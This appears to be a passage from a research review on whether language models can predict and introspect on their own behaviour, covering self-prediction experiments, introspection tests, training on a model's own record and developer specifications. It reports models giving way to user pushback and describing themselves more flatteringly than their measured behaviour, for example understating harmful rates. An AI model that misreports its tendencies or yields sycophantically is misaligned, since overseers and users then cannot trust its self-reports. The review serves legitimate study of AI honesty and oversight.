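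One test closely resembles our worked example. A model answers an exam question correctly, a user pushes back, and Blandfort and Pawar count how often the model abandons its answer in each of many academic subjects. They then ask the model to predict these rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for itself in every subject, and also 0% for "a capable AI assistant". The other models' average rates, which Blandfort and Pawar calculated without asking Llama anything, predicted the subjects in which Llama would give way most often better than Llama's own answers did.

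They scored predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if the two have no linear relation. The table shows the average correlations over all tests and models.

| Information given | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
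| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody, since this is just an average | +0.53 |

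Giving models more information improved their predictions, but asking about "you" did not. The two forms of the question did about equally well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is too small to show that the general question is better. A model's predictions about itself also matched the behaviour of other models almost as closely as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and that they present this theory in the first person.

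Asking models about "you" made their answers more flattering but no more informative. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves in a test of ability. Blandfort and Pawar chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating, although they had predicted in advance that models would understate harmful behaviour.

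The score of +0.04 needs some care because Blandfort and Pawar gave a correlation of zero to any model that predicted the same rate every time, as Llama did. Such a prediction does not distinguish riskier situations from safer ones, but it may still be fairly close to the actual rate. In some tests, the safest models also behaved almost identically in every situation, which left no differences to predict, so Blandfort and Pawar excluded those cases.

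Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The uncertainty range runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Why the experiments disagree

Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost none. The most important difference is probably what the models had to predict. The question "What would your second word be in reply to this prompt?" is about one reply, while "How often do you give way when users push back about chemistry?" is about a tendency across many conversations. Similarly, a person may know what she is about to say but be wrong about how often she interrupts people.

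Blandfort and Pawar tested this explanation by training four models on 30,000 questions about single replies, following Binder and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and the other three models improved too. But the correlation for Llama's descriptions of its general tendencies barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. This is the best evidence that the two abilities are separate, because the same models acquired one without the other.

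They offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model processes a prompt, it has already begun the calculation that would produce its reply, so training may only have to teach it to report part of that calculation. Nothing in the calculation represents how the model would behave in many other conversations. The model would have to recall a general rate from memory, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping a record of its own behavior.

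The studies also use different controls. Showing that a model predicts its own answers better than an untrained model does is weaker evidence than showing that it outperforms a model trained on its behavior, and neither comparison shows whether the word "you" in the question helps. Blandfort and Pawar test that directly with a question about AI agents in general, but this control can reveal a benefit only if models behave differently from one another. In their test of academic ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, since most models do worse on the same subjects. Naphade and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models' replies varied widely, which made any self-knowledge easier to detect.

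This can't be the whole explanation, because self-prediction was also weak in some of Blandfort and Pawar's tests where models differed greatly. However, several of those tests involved long interactions, and the models saw only how each one began. A model may be able to predict its first step but not its later ones.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks from the headline figures. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behaviour of other models, a model's predictions from the exact test questions still added a little information (correlation +0.12, 95% CI 0.05 to 0.20). Some of this information may come from self-knowledge, but it may also come from a better reading of the questions, which another model could have given.

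Studies of related abilities have had the same problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers were about as accurate as probes of a model's own internal activity at predicting whether that model would be correct.

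### Present states and future answers

Some experiments alter a model's internal states instead of comparing the model with outsiders. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns of activity associated with particular concepts to models' internal states and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey does not count a report as introspective if the model could have inferred it by reading its own earlier output, for example by noticing odd sentences in its replies and concluding that something is wrong.

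In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked the word against what it had been preparing to write, which is some evidence that a model's account of its replies is linked to its internal state.

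Passing such tests may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the model's internal activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, no better than guessing. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6%. The classifier did better than chance even on networks with random, untrained weights. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model could learn to report it without any wider view of its own workings.

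Even if a language model could reliably report its present internal state, the report would help most in predicting the next few words, which the model may already be preparing. It would help least in predicting a later reply that depends on what a user says in between.

### Training a model on its own record

A developer who wants a model to know its own tendencies could measure them and train the model on the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using records of how readily each agreed with statements. All four then predicted their own tendency better in categories left out of the training. Llama-3.3-70B's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how readily the models agreed, so each model learned how it had behaved before the training.

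On the measure of agreement, this change was 0.269 for Llama but only 0.051 for Gemma-4-31B. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama's answers partly describe the model as it was before training, while Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in one round. They also suggest that self-prediction settles faster when a model's behaviour changes less. Four models are too few to establish this, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which changed least, ended with the lowest correlation of the four, at 0.72.

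Invented figures show what a fixed point would be here. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of statements, and training it on a record that gives its rate as *r*% produces a model that agrees with

30 + 0.4*r*

per cent of them. After training on the true figure of 60%, the new model reports 60% but agrees with only 54%. If the developer goes back to the original model and trains it on the figure of 54% instead, the result agrees with 51.6%. Further rounds bring the rate closer and closer to 50%, the only figure that remains true of a model trained on it.

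The pollster who had to publish 58% instead of 60% faced a similar problem, as does anyone who announces a prediction. An announced prediction influences a model only during the conversation that contains it, but training changes the model itself and so affects every later run, including runs in which nobody mentions the prediction. A question about a separate run can't be paradoxical for a finished model, but if a developer uses the answers as training material, they can again affect the behavior they predict.

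The developer can still succeed despite this loop. In the example, the rate converges because the model's behaviour changes smoothly with the recorded figure, and by less than the figure does. Real training may not work this way, though none of the four models showed any sign of becoming a contrarian. Binder and colleagues also reported that their models still predicted themselves accurately after the researchers had deliberately changed the models' behaviour through further training, so a self-description does not always have to lag behind.

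Training can also improve a model's predictions without improving its self-knowledge. In the test of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.218 after training on its record. But predictions of Llama's behaviour based on other models' average behaviour also improved, by 0.126, because the training had made Llama more like them. That 0.126 requires no self-knowledge, just as Model A would need none to improve by always saying "I won't", so at most 0.092 of Llama's gain could come from knowledge of itself.

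### What developers publish about expected behaviour

A model asked how it would behave can draw on what its developer has said it should do. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic warns in the preface that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". It also lists models' "limited knowledge of themselves" among the likely reasons AI systems may be unsafe or less useful than they should be.

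The constitution is written mainly for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training, so its content "directly shapes Claude’s behavior". To that extent, its description of Claude is meant to make itself true, like a promise or an announcement to a follower. Anthropic is also wary of what else a model may learn about itself through training. Its example is a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't help. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and might then act accordingly in other situations.

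OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a target for OpenAI's models rather than a claim that they already follow it. In OpenAI's published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Given these figures, a model could quote its developer accurately and still mislead someone who wanted a forecast. Suppose a user asks GPT-5.4 Thinking whether it would follow a certain rule in the Spec, and it replies "Yes, I would." This may be exactly what OpenAI intends, but a forecast should allow for the 13% of tests in which the model did not comply, and for the possibility that this rule is harder to follow than most. A better reply would be "I'm meant to, and in tests I usually follow rules like this." The model can give that reply without introspection if it has access to the results.
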